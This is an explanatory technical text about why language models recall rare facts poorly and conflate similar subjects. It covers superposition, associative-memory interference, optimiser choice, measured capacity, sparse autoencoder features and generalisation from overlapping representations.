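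Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same regimes at somewhat different training set sizes. When he also varied the sparsity, the network switched to real features once each one appeared roughly ten times in the training set. Changing the weight decay didn't change this threshold. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions.

Jermyn then repeated individual examples within a large training set. In a set of 30,000, an example that appeared five times took its own direction and displaced one of the five features. We can roughly estimate how many repeats this takes by comparing the benefits of learning a feature and memorising an example. Learning a feature helps on every example that contains it, and the number of such examples grows with T. Memorising an example that appears R times helps only those R times, but it gets all of that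 example's active features right, and their number grows with the total number of features, N. The benefits balance when R is proportional to T/N. In large sets, the measured boundary for R was close to 0.4T/N.

By this rule, a network needs ten times as many repeats to memorise an example if the training set is ten times as large and the number of features stays the same. A network might therefore learn a separate direction for Lieve Daems from a handful of mentions in a small collection about Flemish poetry, but not from the same number in a large sample of the web. The rule comes from a network with two dimensions, so the trend is more credible than the constant.

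In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, however, Chris Olah found that a few training images took up almost 100 times as much room as was typical, and these tended to be strange images. A network may therefore give a rare example extra room if its general features can't handle it. This is less likely for an obscure poet who resembles several others, because the features she shares with them already predict most of the text about her.

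### How training favours frequent facts

Training adds an imbalance of its own. At the start, the gradient of the loss for an associative memory is roughly

Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ,

where fᵢ is the frequency of fact i. One step of ordinary gradient descent therefore gives each fact a strength proportional to its frequency. If fact A appears 100 times as often as fact B, B's strength is 0.01 of A's, and by the rule for two facts, any overlap above 0.01 between their keys gives the wrong answer. Even two random directions in 768 dimensions usually overlap by more than that, so B can lose to a fact that has nothing to do with it.

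*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) works out how many facts survive such a step. It assumes random keys and answers, many more facts than dimensions (d), and frequencies that fall as rank to the power −a, with a above 1. The most frequent fact adds interference of about 1/√d to every other readout. The fact at rank i has a strength of about i⁻ᵃ, so it stands out only if i is below about d^(1/(2a)), which is about 9 for a = 1.5 and d = 768. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so 9 isn't an actual count, but it is tiny compared with the roughly d² facts that the matrix could hold.

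Training for more steps closes much of the gap. Once the network predicts a frequent fact well, that fact contributes little to the gradient, so rarer facts make up a larger share of it. Kim and colleagues proved that gradient descent eventually approaches the d² limit in a simplified version of longer training. The network learns rare facts last, so stopping training early harms their recall most.

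*How do language models learn facts?* observed this delay in a transformer with 44 million weights trained on invented biographies. The model quickly learned which cities and universities were common overall. Its performance then stalled for a time nearly proportional to the number of people, while its attention layers learned to pass information from a person's name to the point in the text where the answer was needed. It learned facts about individuals only after this stall.

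When some people appeared more often than others, the stall was shorter because the frequent people were enough to train the attention layers. But learning everyone then took longer, because that depends on the people who appear least. Models stored more knowledge overall from uneven data when training was short or the population was large, and changing the distribution during training worked even better. Frequent facts therefore compete with rare ones but also partly help them, by training the attention layers that models use for all facts.

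A fact can also be slow to learn when all facts are equally common. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, analysed a one-layer attention model trained on every combination of S subjects and R relations equally often. When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation, and gradient descent takes longer to learn what depends on the subject, by a factor that grows as √(S/R). With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the factor was about 2. Real text covers far more people than kinds of question about them, so the delay could be much longer. During the delay, a model could predict that the answer is a town but not which town.

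### What the optimiser changes

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects how far rare facts lag behind common ones in training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam, long the standard choice for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the update as a matrix, splits it into perpendicular components called singular directions, and gives them all the same size.

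If all keys and all answers are perpendicular, each fact is one of these components and its size is the fact's frequency. Muon then stores frequent and rare facts equally strongly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* by training a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies followed a power law. SGD, Adam and Muon all soon reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most frequent people. On the rarest, Muon was clearly best, followed by Adam and then SGD.

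Muon helped mostly in the parts of the model that store associations, which are the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content. Using it only there kept most of the gain on rare people, while using it only for the matrices that decide where attention goes gave little. A separate test on ordinary web text showed the same pattern. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout, 3.57 with Muon throughout, 3.59 with Muon only on the storage parts, and 3.89 with Muon only on the other attention matrices.

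Wang and colleagues also proved how large the imbalance can be in a one-layer memory with K facts, when a fifth of the facts make up four-fifths of the data. If one step of gradient descent is just large enough to learn the best-learned fact to a fixed high accuracy, the correct answer for the worst-learned fact gets a probability of at most about K^(−15/16), hardly better than the 1/K of a random guess. With Muon, accuracy on the worst-learned fact is almost as high as on the best. A simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry can do as well as Muon or leave a large gap, depending on how the keys and answers line up with the individual coordinates.

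These proofs assume perpendicular keys, which rules out interference between similar facts. To support this assumption, Wang and colleagues measured angles between 3,000 facts in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and found averages near 90 degrees. But an average over thousands of assorted facts is weak evidence about the few that are nearly alike. Kim and colleagues dropped the assumption, but their keys are random, so no two are especially similar either. They found that one Muon step stores about d^(1 + 1/(2a)) facts, which is d times as many as an SGD step. Muon has this advantage only with large batches of training examples and early in training. Once SGD has stored about d facts, both methods approach the d² limit at the same rate.

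The two-fact memory gives some idea of what Muon does when keys are similar. In the earlier case, with strengths of 1 and 0.3 and an overlap of 0.8, B's key returned A's answer. With the Muon version of the matrix, B's answer scores 0.75 and A's scores 0.66, so B's key returns the right answer. B is now recalled correctly if it appears just over a fifth as often as A, instead of four-fifths as often, because Muon enlarges the weak component that distinguishes the two keys. This calculation covers only two facts and one step, and a crowded memory could behave differently.

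Equal treatment can be a disadvantage. Li and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which Muon made it harder for simple networks to learn representations that several tasks could share.

Adam may also underestimate rare tokens, a bias that longer training doesn't remove. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) examines the output layer, which gives each token a score. Most training batches don't contain a given rare token, and each of these batches lowers the token's score slightly. A batch that does contain it raises the score a lot. SGD adds these changes up, and they balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam divides each change by a running estimate of gradient size, which is largest just after the token appears and then shrinks. This reduces the rise more than the falls that follow.

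Kar solved a simplified case in which the token appears at regular intervals and the optimiser is RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Let κ be the gap between appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory, both counted in steps. When the gap is long, the predicted probability settles at a fraction

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

of the true frequency. The fraction is 0.77 for κ = 1, 0.22 for κ = 5 and 0.03 for κ = 10, and lowering the learning rate doesn't change it. In a small language model with a short optimiser memory, Adam gave the rarest tokens about one fifteenth of their true frequency on average. A memory 50 times as long almost removed the bias.

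This concerns tokens, not facts, but it could affect a fact whose answer is a rare word. If "Aalst" were much rarer than "Kortrijk" in the training text, the bias would lower the score of "Aalst" for every question. Kar notes that large models are pretrained with millions of tokens per batch, so only extremely rare tokens would be affected. Fine-tuning with small batches is more susceptible to the bias.

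### Measured capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a model can hold. They trained models of many sizes on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of weights.

Models that saw each fact 1,000 times during training stored about 2 bits per weight, across a wide range of sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1 bit per weight. One person's details in this data take roughly 50 to 60 bits, so a model with 100 million weights could hold just under four million people at the higher rate and just under two million at the lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this result alongside a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models,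 so the number of bits per weight depends on what is measured.

In the experiment behind the lower figure, every fact appeared 100 times, so none was rare compared with the others. The figure therefore measures what a model stores when training is short, although Allen-Zhu and Li describe it as the rate at which a model stores rare knowledge. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 also stored 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs, a gap that Allen-Zhu and Li traced to a type of feed-forward layer. The gap disappeared at 1,000 exposures.

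Their experiment with junk text is closer to real rarity. They mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored only one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it had without the junk. Even with 300 exposures, it stored a third as much as a model that saw each fact 100 times with no junk. How well a model learns a fact therefore depends on the rest of the training data as well as the number of exposures.

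When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful passage, the loss at 100 exposures fell from 20-fold to twofold. The token added no facts, but it let the model distinguish the passages worth storing, so the original loss wasn't due to a hard limit on space.

### A law of recall for real models

People outside the companies that train large models usually can't count how often a fact appears in the training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models and model variants for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They estimated each topic's frequency from the number of works about it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The counts ranged from 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas to 8.6 million on energy.

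The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service checked each one's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against public records and lowered its score for contradictions. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Because Smith co-founded the service, the other authors compared its ratings with human reviewers'. The ratings matched 94.4 per cent of the time, and the service never classified an invented reference as real.

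For the 16 models that use all their weights on every token, with between 1 and 405 billion weights, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19).

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula predicts a quality score of 0.58 on climate change (1.2 million works) and 0.15 on rural school dropout. Increasing the number of works on a topic tenfold raises the score about as much as doubling the size of the model.

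The formula explains 60 per cent of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and topic frequency adds another 18. Much of the rest comes from differences in training, since two models with 8 billion weights averaged 0.32 and 0.05. Quality rose with topic frequency in all 38 models except Grok 3.

Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The correct references from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion weights. A Llama model with 1 billion weights gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were to the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

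Smith and colleagues explain the curve as a contest between signal and noise. Suppose a fact with frequency f has a signal of strength fᵇ, and the noise is the typical overlap between two random directions, 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts. The model recalls the fact if

fᵇ > 1/√N.

Three more assumptions connect this to what can be measured. N grows as P^g. Within a topic, the frequency of the k-th best-known fact falls as k⁻ᵃ. And every fact in a topic becomes more frequent as S^h when the topic grows. Substituting these in, the model recalls the facts up to a rank proportional to

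P^(g/(2ab)) · S^(h/a).

The logarithm of this is a weighted sum of log P and log S, like the expression inside σ. Smith and colleagues chose the logistic curve itself because quality must stay between 0 and 1, and they describe it as motivated by superposition but not derived from it.

Kim and colleagues' result supports one step of the argument. If the signal is proportional to frequency and N is the width, the rank limit becomes d^(1/(2a)), the same limit they proved for a single step of gradient descent. But they also proved that further training takes the same memory far beyond that limit, so the noise formula fits a memory at the very start of training better than it fits a finished model.

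The ratio of the two fitted coefficients is g/(2bh) = 3.2, because a and the scale of the logistic curve cancel. If N grows no faster than the number of weights, g is at most 1 and bh is at most about 0.16. The fact at a given rank would then have a signal at most 1.4 times as strong in a topic with ten times as many works. This may be because most new papers add new facts instead of repeating old ones, or because a fact's strength grows much more slowly than its frequency, as it would if training stopped strengthening facts that the model already predicts well. The data are consistent with both explanations.

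A bigger difficulty, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge, is that S also counts how many facts a topic has. A model asked for ten papers on energy can choose the most famous out of millions, but for rural school dropout it has to find ten among a few dozen. It could therefore score higher on energy even if it recalled equally frequent papers on the two topics equally well.

Other explanations also predict that recall improves with model size and frequency. A model could fail on rare references because it has run out of storage capacity, or because training ended before it learned them, even if stored facts didn't interfere with each other. The argument also doesn't account for similarity, because it treats all overlaps as random. The biography experiments by Wang and colleagues are better evidence that frequency itself matters, since they varied it directly within one model. The model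 did better on rare people when it was trained with the Muon optimizer on the same data and with the same number of weights, so at least part of the shortfall came from how the model was trained.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the models they are based on, which have at most 405 billion weights. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

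## How similar rare facts are merged into one representation

A network can merge two similar subjects because it lacks the capacity to represent the difference between them or because it has had too little training on them. The two causes may produce answers that look the same, but they require different remedies.

### Merging for lack of room

In the toy examples so far, features became active independently of one another. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks on correlated features, which always became active together but with unrelated strengths. When there was room, the networks gave these features perpendicular directions. When there wasn't, they placed the directions close together, so that each feature raised the other's readout. When even that took too much room, they merged two features a and b into one by storing only (a + b)/√2, the pair's principal component (the single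 combination that captures most of the variation), and discarding the difference, (a − b)/√2.

The one-dimensional toy model shows why collapse can pay. With p again standing for the probability that a feature is active, the expected squared error depends on how the network arranges the two features:

| Arrangement | Features active independently | Features always active together |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | p²/3 | p/3 |
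| One stored, the average guessed for the other | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Merged into (a + b)/√2 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 |

Merging two independent features is no better than dropping one of them, but when the features always occur together, at p = 0.05, merging has about a quarter of the error of either alternative. The remaining error comes from losing the difference between their values. For example, if feature a is 0.9 and feature b is 0.1, the network returns 0.5 for both.

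Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features merged as they became denser, not sparser. They trained networks on six features in three correlated pairs and varied the sparsity. When the features were very sparse, the network kept all six apart in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually collapsed into its principal component. With very dense features, the network did the same as principal component analysis, a standard linear method of compression.

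A likely reason is that different sparse pairs are rarely active at the same time, so six crowded directions seldom interfere with one another. In dense data, different pairs are often active together. Merging the members of each pair leaves only three directions, which can be 120 degrees apart.

All six features were equally sparse in this experiment, so it doesn't show what happens to a pair that is rarer than the others. But the calculation for p = 0.05 shows that storing what a pair has in common removes nearly seven times as much error as storing the difference. A network that had to store less about a rare pair would therefore probably lose the difference first.

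The collapse also doesn't apply directly to the two poets, because no text mentions them together. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to let features interfere if they are never active together, especially when the overlap is negative. Olah and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two sets of 100 features, where only one set could be active at a time. The overlaps between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were large and negative. If a network had one feature for "is Daems" and another for "is Roelants", these toy models suggest that the features would point in opposite directions rather than merge.

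Lack of room could still merge the poets in another way, by removing the features that distinguish them. Features such as "poet", "Flemish" and "schoolteacher" are common because they apply to many people, while "is Daems" is active in only a handful of passages. A network short of room would keep the common features and drop the rare one, as the toy network did when one feature of the pentagon became too rare. If the network also dropped "is Roelants", it would represent both women with only the features they share.

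### Merging for lack of training

Even a network with plenty of room can learn what two facts share long before it learns how they differ. The associative memory, the matrix that returns an answer when given a key, shows this in a few lines. Take two equally frequent facts with keys k_A and k_B of length one and overlap ρ. Start from zero weights and reduce half the squared error by gradient descent in small steps:

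dW/dt = (v_A − Wk_A)k_Aᵀ + (v_B − Wk_B)k_Bᵀ

Time t is the number of exposures to each fact multiplied by the learning rate. Multiplying both sides by the sum of the keys, and then by their difference, gives two separate equations:

d/dt W(k_A + k_B) = (1 + ρ) [(v_A + v_B) − W(k_A + k_B)]

d/dt W(k_A − k_B) = (1 − ρ) [(v_A − v_B) − W(k_A − k_B)]

The memory therefore learns the sum of the answers at a rate of 1 + ρ and their difference at a rate of 1 − ρ. After time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−(1+ρ)t) of the sum and 1 − e^(−(1−ρ)t) of the difference. With an overlap of 0.8, the rates are 1.8 and 0.2, so the sum is learned nine times as fast. The table shows this example during training, assuming perpendicular answers.

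| Training time t | Sum learned | Difference learned | Score of the right answer | Score of the other fact's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 45% | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100% | 86% | 0.93 | 0.07 |

At t = 1, the two facts are largely merged. The right answer still ranks first, but its lead is only 0.18, equal to the fraction of the difference between the facts that the network has learned. Interference from other stored facts could easily erase that lead. By t = 10, the lead is 0.86.

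Rarity matters because t counts exposures. If the common facts in a training run have reached t = 10, a pair of facts that appears a tenth as often is still at t = 1. The gap between the learning rates for the shared part and the differences also widens when more subjects resemble one another. For n keys that all overlap by ρ, the shared part is learned at a rate of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, but each difference is still learned at 1 − ρ. With 100 poets and an overlap of 0.8, the shared part is learned about 400 times as fast as each difference.

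Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found a related effect with a different cause. They studied how a network of two weight matrices, with no nonlinearity between them, learns the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. They broke the training data down into independent distinctions, such as animal against plant or bird against fish. Each has a singular value s, which measures how much of the data it explains. Starting from small weights, the network learns a distinction in a time roughly proportional to 1/s. Broad distinctions explain more of the data, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

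Partway through training, such a network makes errors that its training data doesn't support. For example, it at first predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that the salmon is an animal and that some animals fly. The prediction weakens once the network learns to tell fish from birds. This error resembles conflation, but more training removes it.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated. Under that assumption, a single weight matrix learns all distinctions at about the same time and never makes these passing errors, so the effect they described comes from the network's depth. The two-rate calculation has only one matrix, and its gap comes entirely from the overlap between the keys. It also produces a passing error, in which the score of the other fact's answer rises to 0.34 at about t = 1.4 and then falls.

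Language models have many layers and overlapping keys, so both effects could slow the learning of differences. To isolate the effect of depth, suppose two poets share four of six attributes and have perpendicular inputs. The singular values for what they share and how they differ are in the ratio √10 to √2, so the network learns the shared part about 2.2 times as fast. With 100 such poets, the factor is about 14. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to networks that predict the next word, which also learn concepts with larger singular values faster.

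Elhage and colleagues trained a network that merged features early in training and later separated them. It had three dimensions to represent six features, which came in two correlated sets of three. The network first learned the linear solution that principal component analysis would give, then moved to a better nonlinear one, usually an octahedron in which each feature had its own corner. It had the capacity for all six features from the start, so the early merging was due to lack of training.

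### Telling the causes apart

If facts are merged because the network lacks room, enlarging it should separate them, while further training on the same data should not. If they are merged because the network has had too little training, further training should separate them, while enlarging the network should have little direct effect. This last prediction is less certain in practice, because a wider network's keys may overlap less, which would help it learn the differences between facts faster.

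Weight decay complicates this division. In the two-fact memory, suppose each fact has frequency f and decay shrinks the weights at a rate λ. However long training lasts, the memory learns only a fraction

f(1 − ρ) / (f(1 − ρ) + λ)

of the difference. The formula for the sum has 1 + ρ in place of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8, λ = 0.2 and f = 1, the memory ends up with 90 per cent of the sum and 50 per cent of the difference. If the facts are ten times rarer, it ends up with 47 per cent of the sum and only 9 per cent of the difference. More time doesn't help, and neither does a larger matrix if the overlap stays the same.

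| What limits the difference | A larger network | Longer training on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Separates the facts | Leaves them merged |
| Training | Has little direct effect | Separates the facts |
| Weight decay | Has little direct effect | Leaves them merged |

Image classifiers show an extreme form of merging through weight decay. The last layer of a classifier holds one vector for each class. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified network in which only these vectors and the layer's inputs can change, subject to a limit on their average squared length. When the ratio of examples per common class to examples per rare class was large enough, the best solution gave every rare class the same vector. The network then assigned all the rare classes equal probability for any image. They proved this for the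 limit in which the ratio grows without bound, and their numerical solutions showed it at finite ratios too.

They then trained full-sized classifiers for 350 passes through the data and saw the same collapse. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network collapsed completely when seven classes had 5,000 images each and the other three had one each. With stronger weight decay, the collapse happened at a lower imbalance. In another test, each rare class had only five or six images, and accuracy on those classes fell when the common classes became 1,000 times as large.

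The rare classes merged because they were rare, whether or not they looked alike. Lack of room can't explain the merging, because the last layer in the analysis had at least as many dimensions as there were classes. But the merged vectors represent answers rather than subjects, so the closest equivalent in a language model would be the output vectors of rare tokens, such as rare town names.

### Features that split in larger dictionaries

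Nobody has a list of the features in a large language model, so looking for merged ones requires a tool that finds features first. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the model under study. It has a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and it rebuilds each activation vector x from a few of them:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error in x̂ and the total strength of the active directions, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. If the method works well, each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a type of programming error.

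In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Some broad features in the smallest dictionary split into narrower ones in the larger dictionaries. A single "San Francisco" feature became two features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest, all pointing in similar directions. The two larger dictionaries also had new features, including a group about earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

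Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They also counted each dictionary's live features, which are those that became active at least once in a large sample of text. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so this frequency was a little below one mention per 12 million tokens.

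By this rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. A poet mentioned five times in a trillion tokens would need about 200 billion, if the trend continued that far.

### Whether the model or the dictionary does the merging

A broad feature may come from the dictionary rather than from a merger in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. The model can also specify something by combining general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the frequency threshold came from the model's training or the dictionary's, because both were trained on very similar text.

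A dictionary can merge features that are separate in the activations it is trained on. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from two perpendicular features and trained an autoencoder with only one direction. It found the first feature correctly when the two were independent, but when the second appeared only alongside the first, it learned a mixture with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. An autoencoder with two directions recovered both features when they were merely correlated.

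This is almost the same collapse that Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy networks, and the mixture is close to the principal component of the data. Here the autoencoder merged the features, although they were at right angles in the activations it encoded.

Chanin and colleagues also measured the effect on real activations from Gemma-2-2b, an open model with about 2 billion weights. They added 64 directions to a trained dictionary, continued training, and checked how far the old directions had moved along the new ones. Such movement suggests that the old directions had contained parts of features that now had their own directions. The effect was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 directions or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

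Larger dictionaries have a different problem. They can give a single direction to a combination that the model builds from simpler parts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six directions, one for each colour and shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The penalty on activity favours the larger dictionary because only one direction is active for each object, instead of two.

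Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found signs of this in GPT-2 and Gemma. They moved directions from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these directions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed that information altogether. Others mostly duplicated what was already there, and some of those resembled several of the smaller dictionary's directions. They also trained another autoencoder on the directions themselves, and it broke one for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

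Whether a dictionary has a separate feature for a person doesn't prove whether the model has a separate unit for that person or has merged them with others. Feature splitting on its own is therefore weak evidence of merging in the model. Measuring the model's vectors directly would give better evidence.

### Rare country names

*Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) compared the vectors for country names in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. It grouped the 134 countries whose names are single tokens by how often they appear in BERT's training text. Names in the rarest tenth had an average cosine similarity of 0.610 with one another, compared with 0.582 in the most common tenth. Haiti had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, and France with 21. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word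 Embeddings* (2021) reports a similar contrast between regions, with an average of 31 such neighbours for South American countries and 5 for North American ones.

Countries with rarer names tended to have vectors closer to those of other countries, as we would expect if rarer names were partly merged. But frequency accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in closeness. The figure was 9 per cent when every name appeared in identical sentences, so differences in the test sentences don't explain the result. Some countries may also have similar vectors because the countries themselves are similar, which this measurement can't distinguish from merging.

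Rare names were also harder to predict. When Zhou and colleagues removed country names from sentences, BERT filled in the right one 42 per cent of the time for frequent countries and 26 per cent for infrequent ones. The gap between rich and poor countries, which closely follows frequency, remained in a version of BERT trained on 104 more languages and in a related model trained on far more text. Adding text doesn't by itself separate the causes of merging, because it also adds many more mentions of common countries.

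A more targeted test added 1,000 training sentences about each of 20 countries. Performance rose by 13 per cent on those countries and fell by 3 per cent on the others. The model's size hadn't changed, so the improvement fits a shortage of training better than a shortage of capacity. But the model guessed the 20 countries more than twice as often as before, so some of the gain may have come from favouring their names rather than distinguishing them better.

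### When similar items move together or apart

Training doesn't always draw similar items together. Neuroscientists have several theories of how learning an association between two items changes the brain's representations of them. One theory is that items that occur together become more alike, and another is that they become more distinct, which reduces interference. A third, the non-monotonic plasticity hypothesis, predicts that moderately similar items move apart, while very similar or very different ones stay where they are or move together.

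Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, tested these ideas on six open language models with 1 billion to 9 billion weights. They repeated a pair of tokens many times in the input until the model could predict the second token from the first. The weights stayed fixed, so any learning took place in the activations. For each model, they used 12 pairs at each of 17 levels of initial similarity, from a cosine of 0.1 to 0.95, and measured how the cosine between the pair's last-layer vectors changed.

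While accuracy was still rising, pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.6 moved closer together, and more similar pairs barely moved. Once accuracy levelled off, pairs that started between 0.55 and 0.75 moved apart. Less similar pairs were still closer than at the start, and the most similar pairs were mostly stable on average.

That average included pairs that faced different amounts of competition. Kolling and colleagues estimated each pair's competition by measuring how close the second token's vector was to those of 1,000 other tokens that could have followed the first. With more competition, pairs ended up further apart at every level of initial similarity. Very similar pairs separated when competition was moderate or high and stayed about as similar when it was low.

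The order resembles the two-rate calculation, in which a memory learns what two facts share before it learns how they differ. But the two tokens in each pair had to become associated, whereas Daems and Roelants have to lead to different answers. Kolling and colleagues also chose the pairs for the angles between their vectors rather than their meaning. A closer test of merging would track the keys of two similar people through training, in models of several sizes, and vary how often the text mentions them.

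## When blending helps a model infer what it was never told

Interference can also push a readout towards the right answer. In the two-fact example (strengths of 1 for A and 0.3 for B, with an overlap of 0.8), A's answer displaced B's. If both subjects have the same answer, the leak from A instead adds to B's weak signal, and it supplies an answer even if the memory never stored B.

| | A and B share the answer | A and B have different answers |
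|---|---|---|
| B stored with strength 0.3 | Right answer scores 1.1 | Right answer scores 0.3, A's scores 0.8 |
| B never stored | Right answer scores 0.8 | Right answer scores 0, A's scores 0.8 |

The overlap is the same in both columns, so it produces a good inference if the two subjects share the attribute and a conflation if they don't. If similar subjects share an attribute with probability q, a memory that never stored B answers correctly with probability q. This probability might be close to 1 for the language a Flemish poet wrote in. It is much lower for a birthplace, though a guess based on a similar poet is probably still better than picking one of 800 cities at random.

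Overlap is less useful for a fact that the memory did store. If nothing else leaked into B's readout, its own strength of 0.3 would be enough to retrieve the right answer, and overlap could only do harm. But if unrelated facts give a different answer a score of 0.5, B's answer scores too low on its own. Overlap with A raises it above 0.5 if A and B share the same answer.

When many subjects are similar, their leaks add up. Suppose the memory never stored Daems's language but holds ten poets whose keys each overlap hers by 0.6, all stored at a strength of 0.3. If eight of them wrote in Dutch and two in French, Dutch scores 1.44 and French 0.36. If the ten came from ten different towns, every town scores 0.18, and a small disturbance determines which one the memory returns. The memory returns an answer in both cases, and only the narrow margin in the second indicates that it has no real evidence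 for its answer.

### Generalisation from shared patterns

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this effect "interference" when the task is to remember unrelated items accurately, and "generalisation" when the items are related. For example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. If they then learn that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, their estimate for gorillas should fall, though perhaps not all the way to where it started.

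A network can do this if the pattern for each ape has two parts, one common to all apes and one that distinguishes that ape from the others. In the matrix memory, for example, suppose the patterns for any two apes overlap by 0.8, and an output of 1 means "likes onions" while 0 means "doesn't". The weights start at zero, and error correction adjusts them until the memory gives the correct output for every ape in its training data, which doesn't include gorillas.

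| What the memory learns | Chimpanzee score from the shared part | Chimpanzee score from its own part | Gorilla score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees like onions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chimpanzees do, gibbons and orangutans don't | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| All three like onions | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

For gorillas, the model can use only the shared part, so their score depends on how much of the knowledge about onions is stored there. Supporting examples move that knowledge into the shared part, while contrary examples move it into the part specific to chimpanzees. Blending therefore becomes more selective with training, but only if the training data contain enough similar subjects to show which attributes they share.

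Hinton and colleagues also concluded that such a memory has no sharp line between remembering and plausible reconstruction. A pattern may be stable because the network stored it, or because several other stored patterns happen to support it. A correct answer about Daems's language could arise either way, and the answer alone wouldn't show which.

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, simulated a case in which a network retains the general pattern but loses the individual examples. A boy sees many dogs, each only once and each with a different name. In the simulation, 16 units represented a dog's appearance and eight represented its name. Each of 50 dogs was a distorted version of a typical dog, with a 20 per cent chance that each feature was reversed. The network learned to complete the typical dog from a fragment,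 and responded more strongly to it than to any distorted version. It learned no link between the typical dog and any name.

In another simulation, the boy repeatedly met two particular dogs, Rover and Fido, and also met a series of new ones that his father called "dog". After 50 rounds, the network could retrieve the right appearance from each of the three names, and the right name from each appearance. Rover differed from the typical dog in only one of the 16 features, but the connections from that feature to the distinctive parts of Rover's name had become strong.

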